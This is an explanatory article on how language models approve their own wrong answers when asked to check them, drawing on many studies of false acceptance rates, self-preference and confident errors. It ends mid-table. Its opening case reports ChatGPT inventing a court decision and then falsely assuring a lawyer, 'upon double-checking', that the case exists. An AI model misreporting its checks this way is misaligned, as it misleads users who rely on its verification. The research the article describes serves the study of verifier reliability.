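# Language models accepting their own false answers

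## What is a false acceptance?

A false acceptance occurs when a language model is asked to check its own answer and approves it even though it is wrong. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, and their answers can be fluent but wrong. One simple safeguard is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. Developers use the model's response to filter answers, choose among several, or decide whether to revise one.

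In a well-documented example from early 2023, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in a New York lawsuit, asked ChatGPT for court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. ChatGPT supplied several, including a nonexistent case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a year, court, volume and page number. When Schwartz later asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT answered yes. When he asked for a source, it replied that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis (the AI Incident Database reproduces this reply). The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records that the clerk of the court named in the citation confirmed the decision was not authentic, and that the volume and page belong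 to an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

The invention is the better-known failure, usually called hallucination. The approval is a separate one, and it can happen with any kind of wrong answer: a slip in arithmetic, a popular myth, a proof with a hole in it. To keep the two apart it helps to name the roles. The generator is the model in the role of producing an answer, and the verifier is the model in the role of judging whether a given answer is correct. In self-verification the same model plays both roles, and nobody gives it a reference answer to compare against. (Researchers do hold a reference answer, but they use it only afterwards, to score the verdicts.)

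### Ways of asking for a check

The best-known early method measures the model's verdict as a probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had produced itself, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended the prompt with "The proposed answer is:". They then measured the probability the model gave to "(A)" as the next piece of text, which they called P(True). A cut-off at 0.5 turns this score into an acceptance or a rejection.

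The largest model had 52 billion parameters and was tested on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, code and a word-prediction task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the scores tended to bunch near 50% and were poor estimates of how often the answers were correct.

The method is still in use. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probability of every common spelling of "True", does the same for "False", and divides the first sum by the total of the two. How well this score separates right answers from wrong ones can depend a good deal on the prompt's wording. Phalod measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one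 small model on a test of common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.548 with the default prompt and 0.620 with a prompt that presented the task as an audit.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models reason through the problem and the proposed answer before putting "correct" or "incorrect" in a box at the end. They chose this format because earlier work had found it more stable than multiple choice. Writing out its reasoning also gives the verifier room to redo a calculation, which it lacks when it answers only True or False.

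The setting of the check also varies. The verifier may work in the same conversation, where it can see its earlier reasoning, or in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that includes the question and answer but not the reasoning. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fresh context to check answers about medical images, giving the verifier only the image, the question and the frozen answer.

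There is little direct evidence that a model reviews an answer better in a fresh context, although a conversation full of arguments for the answer might anchor the model to it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the same session. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% on F1, which balances errors found against false reports, and a single review in the same session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear lead for fresh sessions, but that lead came from the first of three runs. A second review in the same session scored lower, at 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the fresh reviewer also could not see the original request, so the comparison with a single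 review changed two things at once. The errors were planted, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how a model treats its own mistakes.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and then checks all 100 answers.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 12 | 30 |
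| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Real rates can be this high; Jin and colleagues measured an average of 71% for six models on medical images. The false share of accepted answers is the fraction of them that are wrong, here 18 of 81, or 22%.

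People confuse the last two rates easily, and they answer different questions. The false acceptance rate describes the verifier's treatment of errors. The false share is what a user who sees only approved answers will run into, and it depends on how many errors there were to begin with. If s is the solve rate (the probability that the generator answers correctly on one attempt), T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then

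false share = (1 − s)F / [(1 − s)F + sT].

If the same verifier checks answers to harder questions, of which the generator solves only 20%, the share of accepted answers that are false rises from 22% to 73%.

Papers usually call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, but sometimes give it as one minus the true negative rate or call it a blind-spot rate. The phrase "false alarm" refers to opposite errors in different papers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses it for accepting a wrong answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats rejection as the positive result, so it uses "false alarm" for rejecting a right answer and "miss" for a false acceptance.

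Another measure is verdict accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the truth, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses to score self-verification. In the example, it is 63 plus 12 out of 100, or 75%, even though the verifier accepts most of the wrong answers. A verifier that accepted every answer would score only five points lower, at 70%.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as the generator improves. At a solve rate of 95%, the rubber stamp scores 95%, while the verifier in the example, which at least catches some errors, scores 87.5%. Lu and colleagues also find accuracy alone an incomplete guide and propose "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solve rate. At the example's original solve rate of 70%, 78% of accepted answers are right, so the gain is about eight points. Jin and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on right answers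 and on wrong ones. By this measure the verifier in the example scores 65% and the rubber stamp scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Too lenient, or unable to tell

A false acceptance rate of 60% can have two different causes. The verifier may detect signs that an answer is wrong but reject it only when those signs are very strong, or it may be unable to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

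Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Imagine that each answer leaves the verifier with a score for how sound it seems. Right answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the verifier accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Bias, or the criterion c, is the position of the cut-off. When acceptance counts as the positive response, a negative c means a lenient verifier. The standard formulas, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to models' refusals of unsafe requests, become

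d′ = z(T) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For the verifier in the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c is −0.77. So it has some ability to discriminate and a strong lean towards yes.

Moving the cut-off could lower the model's false acceptance rate to 20%, and so could improving discrimination while keeping true acceptance at 90%.

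| Verifier | d′ | c | True acceptance | False acceptance | False share of accepted | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.03 | −0.77 | 90% | 60% | 22% | 75% |
| Stricter cut-off only | 1.03 | 0.33 | 57% | 20% | 13% | 64% |
| Better discrimination | 2.12 | −0.22 | 90% | 20% | 9% | 87% |

The stricter verifier rejects 30 of the 70 right answers and has a lower accuracy than the rubber stamp. It may still be the right choice where a wrong answer does serious harm, but it is no better at spotting errors. Jin and colleagues showed the same effect with real data in a control where they randomly revoked some of a model's acceptances on one set of medical questions. False acceptance fell from 72% to 66%, but balanced accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 55.3%.

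Kumaran and colleagues tested a model that had a lower false acceptance rate on the task where it was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, judge its own answers with a single letter, Y or N. On trivia questions, it accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a very lenient c of −1.34. Another task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the neutral items, where the correct answer is "neither", the model accepted only 34% of its wrong answers, half the trivia rate, but also only 55% of its right ones. Its d′ there was 0.53, less than a third of the trivia figure, and its cut-off was close to neutral.

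If the bell-curve model holds for the trivia answers, a neutral cut-off with the same discrimination would accept about 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. No cut-off will separate right from wrong nearly as well on the sentence task, because the model's judgments lack the information needed to tell them apart. One practical advantage of a score like P(True) is that an operator can move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 and see the effect, whereas a written "correct" has its cut-off built in.

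Changes to a prompt can also shift leniency while looking like changes in skill. Chen and colleagues had five models review another system's recommendations. They varied how elaborately the system described its own checking, and whether labels tied each piece of evidence to the option it described. The reviewers caught nearly every planted error in all conditions, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the descriptions grew more detailed. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced this effect but did not remove it. By contrast, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, shifted both sensitivity and criterion.

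### Why checking looked easier than answering

The hope behind self-verification is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding a root of x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 = 0 takes some work, but checking the proposed root 5 takes one line of arithmetic: 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. Similarly, someone who tries to factor 8,051 by dividing by each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find a factor, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If answers in general were like this, a model could make mistakes when generating answers and still catch them when checking.

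Kadavath and colleagues found that keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 helped larger models more. They took this to fit the intuition that "verification is often easier than generation".

The equation and the factorisation can each be checked by a test that does not repeat the search for the answer. The proposed answer contains everything the test needs, and a wrong answer fails it. The verifier must also carry out the test correctly. A verifier that finds "83 × 97" plausible without multiplying the numbers gains nothing from the asymmetry.

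For many questions, a model working alone has no independent way to check its answer. Jin and colleagues argue that, with medical images, a verifier checking which side of a scan shows a lesion has to find the lesion again and may misread the scan in the same way. Recalling a fact is similar, since a model asked to confirm a date has only its training to go on, as it did when it produced the date.

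Kumaran and colleagues argue that a model reading a finished answer performs a different computation from the one that produced it, just as people sometimes fail to recall a name yet recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers, which fits that view. A second look can therefore help even without a clean test, though it is harder to say how much it helps on problems the model cannot solve. For *Varghese*, there was a clean test outside the model, because the cited page in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter contains a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

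## How often do models accept their own wrong answers?

Published false acceptance rates range from under 1% to 84%, and both extremes come from GPT-4 checking plans for rearranging blocks. The rate depends heavily on the task and the prompt, and also on which wrong answers the verifier has to judge. Two broad studies, one on text and one on medical images, better show what is typical. They also test whether a model accepts its own errors more often than those of other models.

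### Thirty-seven models on nine tasks

The text study, by Lu and colleagues, covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. Some are base models, trained only to continue text, and others are post-trained, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and reason. The study counts base and post-trained versions as separate families, for a total of seven families.

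Six of the nine datasets are established tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME), everyday common sense (CSQA), difficult science questions (GPQA), and two parts of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers generated the other three: Sudoku grids with 12 missing cells, four-by-four matrix multiplications, and small logic puzzles (3SAT) where the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

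Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. The prompt described the judging model as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, so nothing in it indicated when an answer was the model's own.

Among the 21 post-trained models, those that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. But they tended to accept a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

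### What a check is worth

Verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solve rate, puts a value on the check as a filter. Suppose a developer keeps drawing answers from the generator until the verifier accepts one. With no limit on the number of draws, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the share of accepted answers that are right, which is also called precision. The gain is therefore the most that this procedure can add to the solve rate. With s, T and F for the solve rate, the true acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate,

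gain = sT / [sT + (1 − s)F] − s = s(1 − s)(T − F) / [sT + (1 − s)F].

The gain is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It also shrinks as the solve rate approaches 100%, because few errors are left to filter out. The verifier from the earlier example of 100 answers adds about eight points at a solve rate of 70%, but would add 1.6 points at 95%.

Lu and colleagues compared this prediction with real resampling, using all 144 pairings of 12 models and up to ten attempts per problem. Predicted gains correlated with actual gains, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

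Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Stronger solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did, partly because they had less room to improve. That does not explain the rise in false acceptance, because the rate is the share of wrong answers accepted and does not depend directly on how many wrong answers there are.

In every setting, gains were also higher on Sudoku, 3SAT and both kinds of mathematics problem than on the other tasks. A completed Sudoku grid needs only 27 short checks (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), however long it took to find. The obvious way to check a matrix product is to multiply again, and a randomised shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, saves little work on matrices this small. Checking an answer about science or common sense takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Even on Sudoku, 3SAT and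 mathematics, self-verification gained little.

Some tests require both reasoning and knowledge. Phalod tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of these, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. The model's self-verification scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.886. On a test of common misconceptions, the same model's AUROC was only 0.667, and a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning scored 0.494, no better than guessing.

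### Why stronger models approve more of their errors

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest model families gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can catch, the errors left in its final answers are mainly ones its checking misses, and another round of the same checking will tend to miss them too.

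Even if models didn't have this habit, a selection effect could explain why false acceptance rose with verifier strength in self-verification but fell in the cross-family setting. A weak model gets easy questions wrong, and some of those mistakes are easy to spot. A strong model errs mostly on hard questions, where its judgment is also likely to be worst, so it faces harder errors when it checks its own answers. In the cross-family setting, every verifier sees errors from a similar range of models, including weak ones, so a stronger verifier would accept fewer of them.

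Similarity between models also seems to matter. For pairs of different models, Lu and colleagues compared the solutions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This measure may partly reflect how strong the models are, since two strong models will often agree because both are right. But Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure, based on the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable each solver's text was in general.

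Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' solve rates by 35.4% on average. It also increased the share of their own wrong answers that they accepted, but made them much more useful for checking answers from other model families.

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of who made an error from the effect of how hard the error is to detect. Separating them requires an experiment in which different verifiers judge the same wrong answers, and the medical study includes one.

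### The audit on medical images

In their VeriMap audit, Jin and colleagues tested six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five sets of questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and this rate varied little between datasets, from about 68% to 76%. Accepting a wrong answer was more common than rejecting a correct one in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

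The verifiers got 48.5% of their verdicts wrong. Their balanced accuracy averaged between 52% and 60% depending on the dataset, where guessing would score 50%. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

These models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images seem to make false acceptance more common. In all five models tested, it was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. So 71% is a poor estimate for chatbots in general. Rates also vary widely on text, as Gemma's did between trivia and sentence questions.

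### Separating leniency from the own-error effect

A verifier that approves nearly everything will approve nearly all of its own errors, so a high rate of accepting them is not evidence of favouritism. The own-error effect is the extra tendency of a verifier to accept a wrong answer when it produced the answer itself. To measure this effect, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The verifiers worked in fresh contexts, and the prompt did not name the model that produced each answer.

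Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of model B's. A may favour its own errors, or they may just be more convincing. B's verdicts on the same errors help to distinguish these explanations. If B also accepts 80% of A's errors and 60% of its own, A's errors are more convincing and neither model favours its own. If B instead accepts 60% of A's errors and 80% of its own, each model is more lenient with its own errors.

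With six models and five datasets, a regression makes this comparison for all the pairs at once. In simplified form,

log[p / (1 − p)] = v + g + d + k × (same model) + random terms,

where p is the probability that the verifier accepts the wrong answer. The term v captures the verifier's general leniency, g how persuasive the generator's errors are, and d the dataset. The term k, which has its own value for each verifier, counts only when verifier and generator are the same model. The random terms absorb differences between individual questions and inputs, and a verifier's particular leniency on a given question. A model that combines such random terms with fixed ones is called a mixed-effects model.

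The exponential of k is an odds ratio, and a value above 1 means the verifier is more likely to accept its own wrong answer than an equivalent one from another model. The ratio ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models. If a verifier has a 60% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer, a ratio of 2.32 raises that to 78% for an equivalent answer of its own, and 8.53 raises it to 93%. The ratios apply to a given question, so the average difference over all questions can be smaller.

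A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right, again with all six models as verifiers. The last two columns below show how much more often, in percentage points, each verifier accepted its own answers than those of other models.

| Verifier | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers |
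|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The models' extra acceptance of their own answers averages 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant for the six models together (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but much of it comes from Gemma-4, and in two models it is slightly reversed. So most of the effect looks like a general tendency of models to agree with their own answers, with some additional leniency towards wrong ones.

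If the average own-error effect of 17.6 points carried over to the full audit, these verifiers would still accept about 53% of other models' errors. Most of the false acceptance would therefore remain even if the own-error effect disappeared.

### When the verifier chooses between two answers

In related research, a model chooses the better of two answers, one of which is its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate solver among the judges tested, chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time on a set of mathematics problems and 73% of the time on MMLU. On both tests, stronger models chose their own wrong answers at a higher rate, although they made fewer errors overall. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced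 this rate.

These figures don't control for difficulty. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, regardless of who wrote each one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the judge chose it. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty on such questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

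Some self-preference remained in an experiment that accounted for question difficulty, and it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, three other models judged which response was better. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference for their own inferior responses, but the extra preference was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This fits the rise in false acceptance that Lu and colleagues found in stronger models.

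Jin and colleagues used a similar control, but the own-error effect remained in all six of their models. The format may explain part of the difference, because a judge given two answers can compare the wrong one with a better one, while a verifier given a single answer has nothing to compare it with unless it generates an alternative. The tasks and models also differ, so the two studies do not give a single estimate of the effect's size.

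There is less evidence on more capable models. *PROVE* (2026) presents a method for detecting false answers about medical images and applies it with four models. It reports that all four did worst on their own outputs, but that GPT-5.4 still reached an AUROC of 0.801 on its own answers, compared with 0.642 to 0.648 for the other three. On hard mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5, was worst at catching its own errors.

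### Looking again at the same image

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the medical verifiers approved so many errors because they relied too little on the image. The researchers took answers that a verifier had accepted, replaced the image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and type of task, and asked again. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the correct ones. A pooled count in the appendix gives 74.3% and 79.6%.

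Some verdicts changed, so the image had some influence. But the swap overturned wrong acceptances only four or five points more often than right ones. The test is also imprecise, because the most similar image may show the same finding, in which case the verdict should stay the same.

Directing the verifier to the relevant part of the image made it stricter, but did not make it measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones either. On 194 model-question pairs, marking the region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to that region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8.

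Another possibility was that the proposed answer influenced the verifier. To test this, the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count in the appendix, only 125 of 1,503 new answers (8.3%) were correct. Another 16% contained a different error or remained unresolved.

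Most errors came back without the proposed answer, so it cannot be their main source. This also suggests how the own-error effect could arise without a model recognising its own writing. A verifier that misreads the scan the same way each time will judge its earlier answer correct, while another model's error may conflict with its reading. Jin and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but they mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

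### Planning and the 84% figure

The highest rate in this literature comes from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks through legal moves. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then checked it with a separate prompt. If it rejected the plan, it tried again using its own feedback, until it accepted one or had gone through 15 rounds. VAL, a program that tests whether plans work, then judged the final plans. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, or 84%.

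This percentage covers only final plans. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so bad plans that it had correctly rejected earlier are not counted. If a generator produced only wrong plans and the verifier had just a 20% chance of accepting each one, the verifier would still accept a wrong plan within 15 rounds 96% of the time.

The paper's other numbers allow a rough correction. GPT-4 produced an average of 3.48 plans per problem, which implies that it rejected about 248 earlier plans. If all of those were invalid, it accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate per plan is between 13% and 84%. Even so, 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, or 41%, did not work.

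In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4's verdicts separately from the loop. They added three tasks. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving connected points different colours. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and properties disguised.

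| Task | False acceptance | True acceptance | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as verifier | Solved with a reliable checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 79.3% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 4.2% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 84.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In two of these tasks, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers, including about 96% of the correct graph colourings and 97% of the correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its false acceptance rates there were low because it rejected almost everything. In graph colouring, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The loop discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones, so the share of graph colourings solved fell from 16% to 2%.

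GPT-4 wrote only 100 of the 4,100 Game of 24 expressions in this test. The researchers constructed the rest, for example by changing one number in a correct solution. On its own expressions, 71% of GPT-4's verdicts were right, compared with 83% to 96% on the wrong expressions that the researchers had made. GPT-4 could be worse at spotting its own errors, but its 100 expressions also came from the hardest tenth of the problems.

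Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict had mixed results. In the Game of 24, false acceptance fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and true acceptance rose to 95.7%. In Blocksworld, false acceptance fell from 18.6% to 7.5%, but true acceptance also fell, from 84.5% to 76.1%. Most of the change in Blocksworld came from a stricter cut-off for accepting answers, since d′, which measures how well the model separates correct answers from wrong ones, rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1.

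Later models did much better at Blocksworld when the prompt specified how to check. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules of the task and told it to take each action in turn, test whether its preconditions held, and write down the resulting state. Self-checking raised the share of problems solved from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model checked five times and the majority decided. With a perfect checker, the share was 91.5%.

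Most of the improvement came from the rules and step-by-step instructions in the prompt. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, the full prompt raised the solve rate from about 56% to 79.5%. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning, the solve rate was 57.5%. The loop then also made fewer calls to the model, about 3,400 instead of 6,100, because the verifier accepted plans sooner.

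These gains are much larger than those Lu and colleagues found for self-verification. Planning suits a verifier well because it can check each move against explicit rules without searching for a plan again. In this loop, the generator also used the criticism of its earlier attempts. The method did not improve Gemma 2 27B's results on Blocksworld. Even with Gemini, false acceptance was the most common remaining error, and false rejections were very rare.

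## Why do confident factual errors and common misconceptions pass?

A model that checks its own answer without outside help can only use the memory that produced it. Whether it catches an error therefore depends on whether the right answer is in that memory and how strongly the model favours the wrong one.

A model that names the wrong national animal for Greenland may be picking an Arctic animal more or less at random. It may also give a wrong answer with high confidence because it never learned the right one or learned something false. Or it may correctly answer "the polar bear" to one wording of the question and confidently name a different animal when the wording changes.

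Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort factual errors by both knowledge and certainty, which gives four combinations.

| | Model is unsure | Model is sure |
|---|---|---|
| It never gives the right answer | A guess | A confident error with no right answer to set against it |
| It gives the right answer when asked differently | A slip | A confident error despite knowledge |

A model that reviews its own answer is most likely to catch an error when the answer was a guess, because it already gives other answers some probability. Confident errors are harder to catch, even when the model encodes the right answer.

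### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

To test what models know, Simhi and colleagues asked three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right. Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between. The models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

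The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some were instructions to be accurate, some were written in the voice of a hesitant user, and others resembled ordinary requests. One described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to barely pass a test. The models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Even the instructions to be accurate led to errors. Llama had correctly answered "polar bear" but changed its answer to "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate."

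Six right answers might not prove much about what is stored in a model, so Simhi and colleagues tested the division in another way. They averaged a model's internal states over true answers (F) and over false ones (H), and added the difference to its state E as it answered new questions:

E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the push. This technique, called steering, supplies no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has them. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. That supports the division, although most errors of both kinds survived.

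The study also had to define certainty, and it used three measures. The first was the probability of the answer's first token, and the second was the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. The cut-off was stricter than it would have been with the natural proportions, because models rarely give wrong answers to questions they know the answer to.

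Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions the models knew the answers to were still classed as certain. The range partly reflects how certainty was measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability but 20% by semantic entropy.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its certainty less informative. About 20% of the original Mistral's errors had a first-piece probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B's errors had about the same certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar range, 10% to 40%, using two prompts, one written in the voice of a child with a school project.

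Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed. HACK compared Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions under pairs of prompts and found an average overlap of 41% (shared errors divided by all errors in either set). Random samples of the model's errors, matched in size, overlapped by 14%. Something about these questions seems to lead the model to a wrong answer.

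These figures measure how sure a model is while it produces an answer. They are not false acceptance rates, because the model might still reject the answer on review. HACK comes closest to testing self-verification when it compares methods for avoiding errors, one of which prompts the model to reflect on its answer. The prompting methods did worst on errors that the model made confidently despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much less well on these confident ones. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states did best on them.

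The researchers provoked the errors they studied, and errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. The test for knowledge can also miss facts, since other research has found some that a model encodes internally but consistently fails to produce. Still, when a model has answered correctly six times out of six, a verifier might get the right answer back by wording its check differently. This is less likely to work when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

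### Errors that come back unchanged

One inexpensive way to catch guesses is to ask the same question several times. A model that makes up a date will often make up a different one on the next attempt, whereas a fact it has learned well should come back unchanged. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this idea into a score. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. In its simplest form, with p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of answers in each group,

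entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers have the same meaning, and 0.64 if ten have one meaning and five have another. Low entropy counts as evidence that the answer is correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this method misses. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate randomness. They classed a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

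A model can repeat a wrong answer 15 times without being nearly certain of it, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes agreement more likely. This temperature squares the probabilities and then rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and at a temperature of 1 the model would choose a wrong name 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. At 0.5, it would choose the wrong name 94.1% of the time and the right one 5.9% of the time, so the chance of 15 wrong names in a row is 0.941¹⁵, or about 40%. For some self-consistent errors, then, the model may occasionally give the right answer at a higher temperature.

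Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

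The researchers then tested how well existing methods, including P(True) and semantic entropy, detect each kind. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

| Model and questions | P(True), self-consistent errors | P(True), inconsistent errors | Semantic entropy, self-consistent errors | Semantic entropy, inconsistent errors |
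|---|---|---|---|---|
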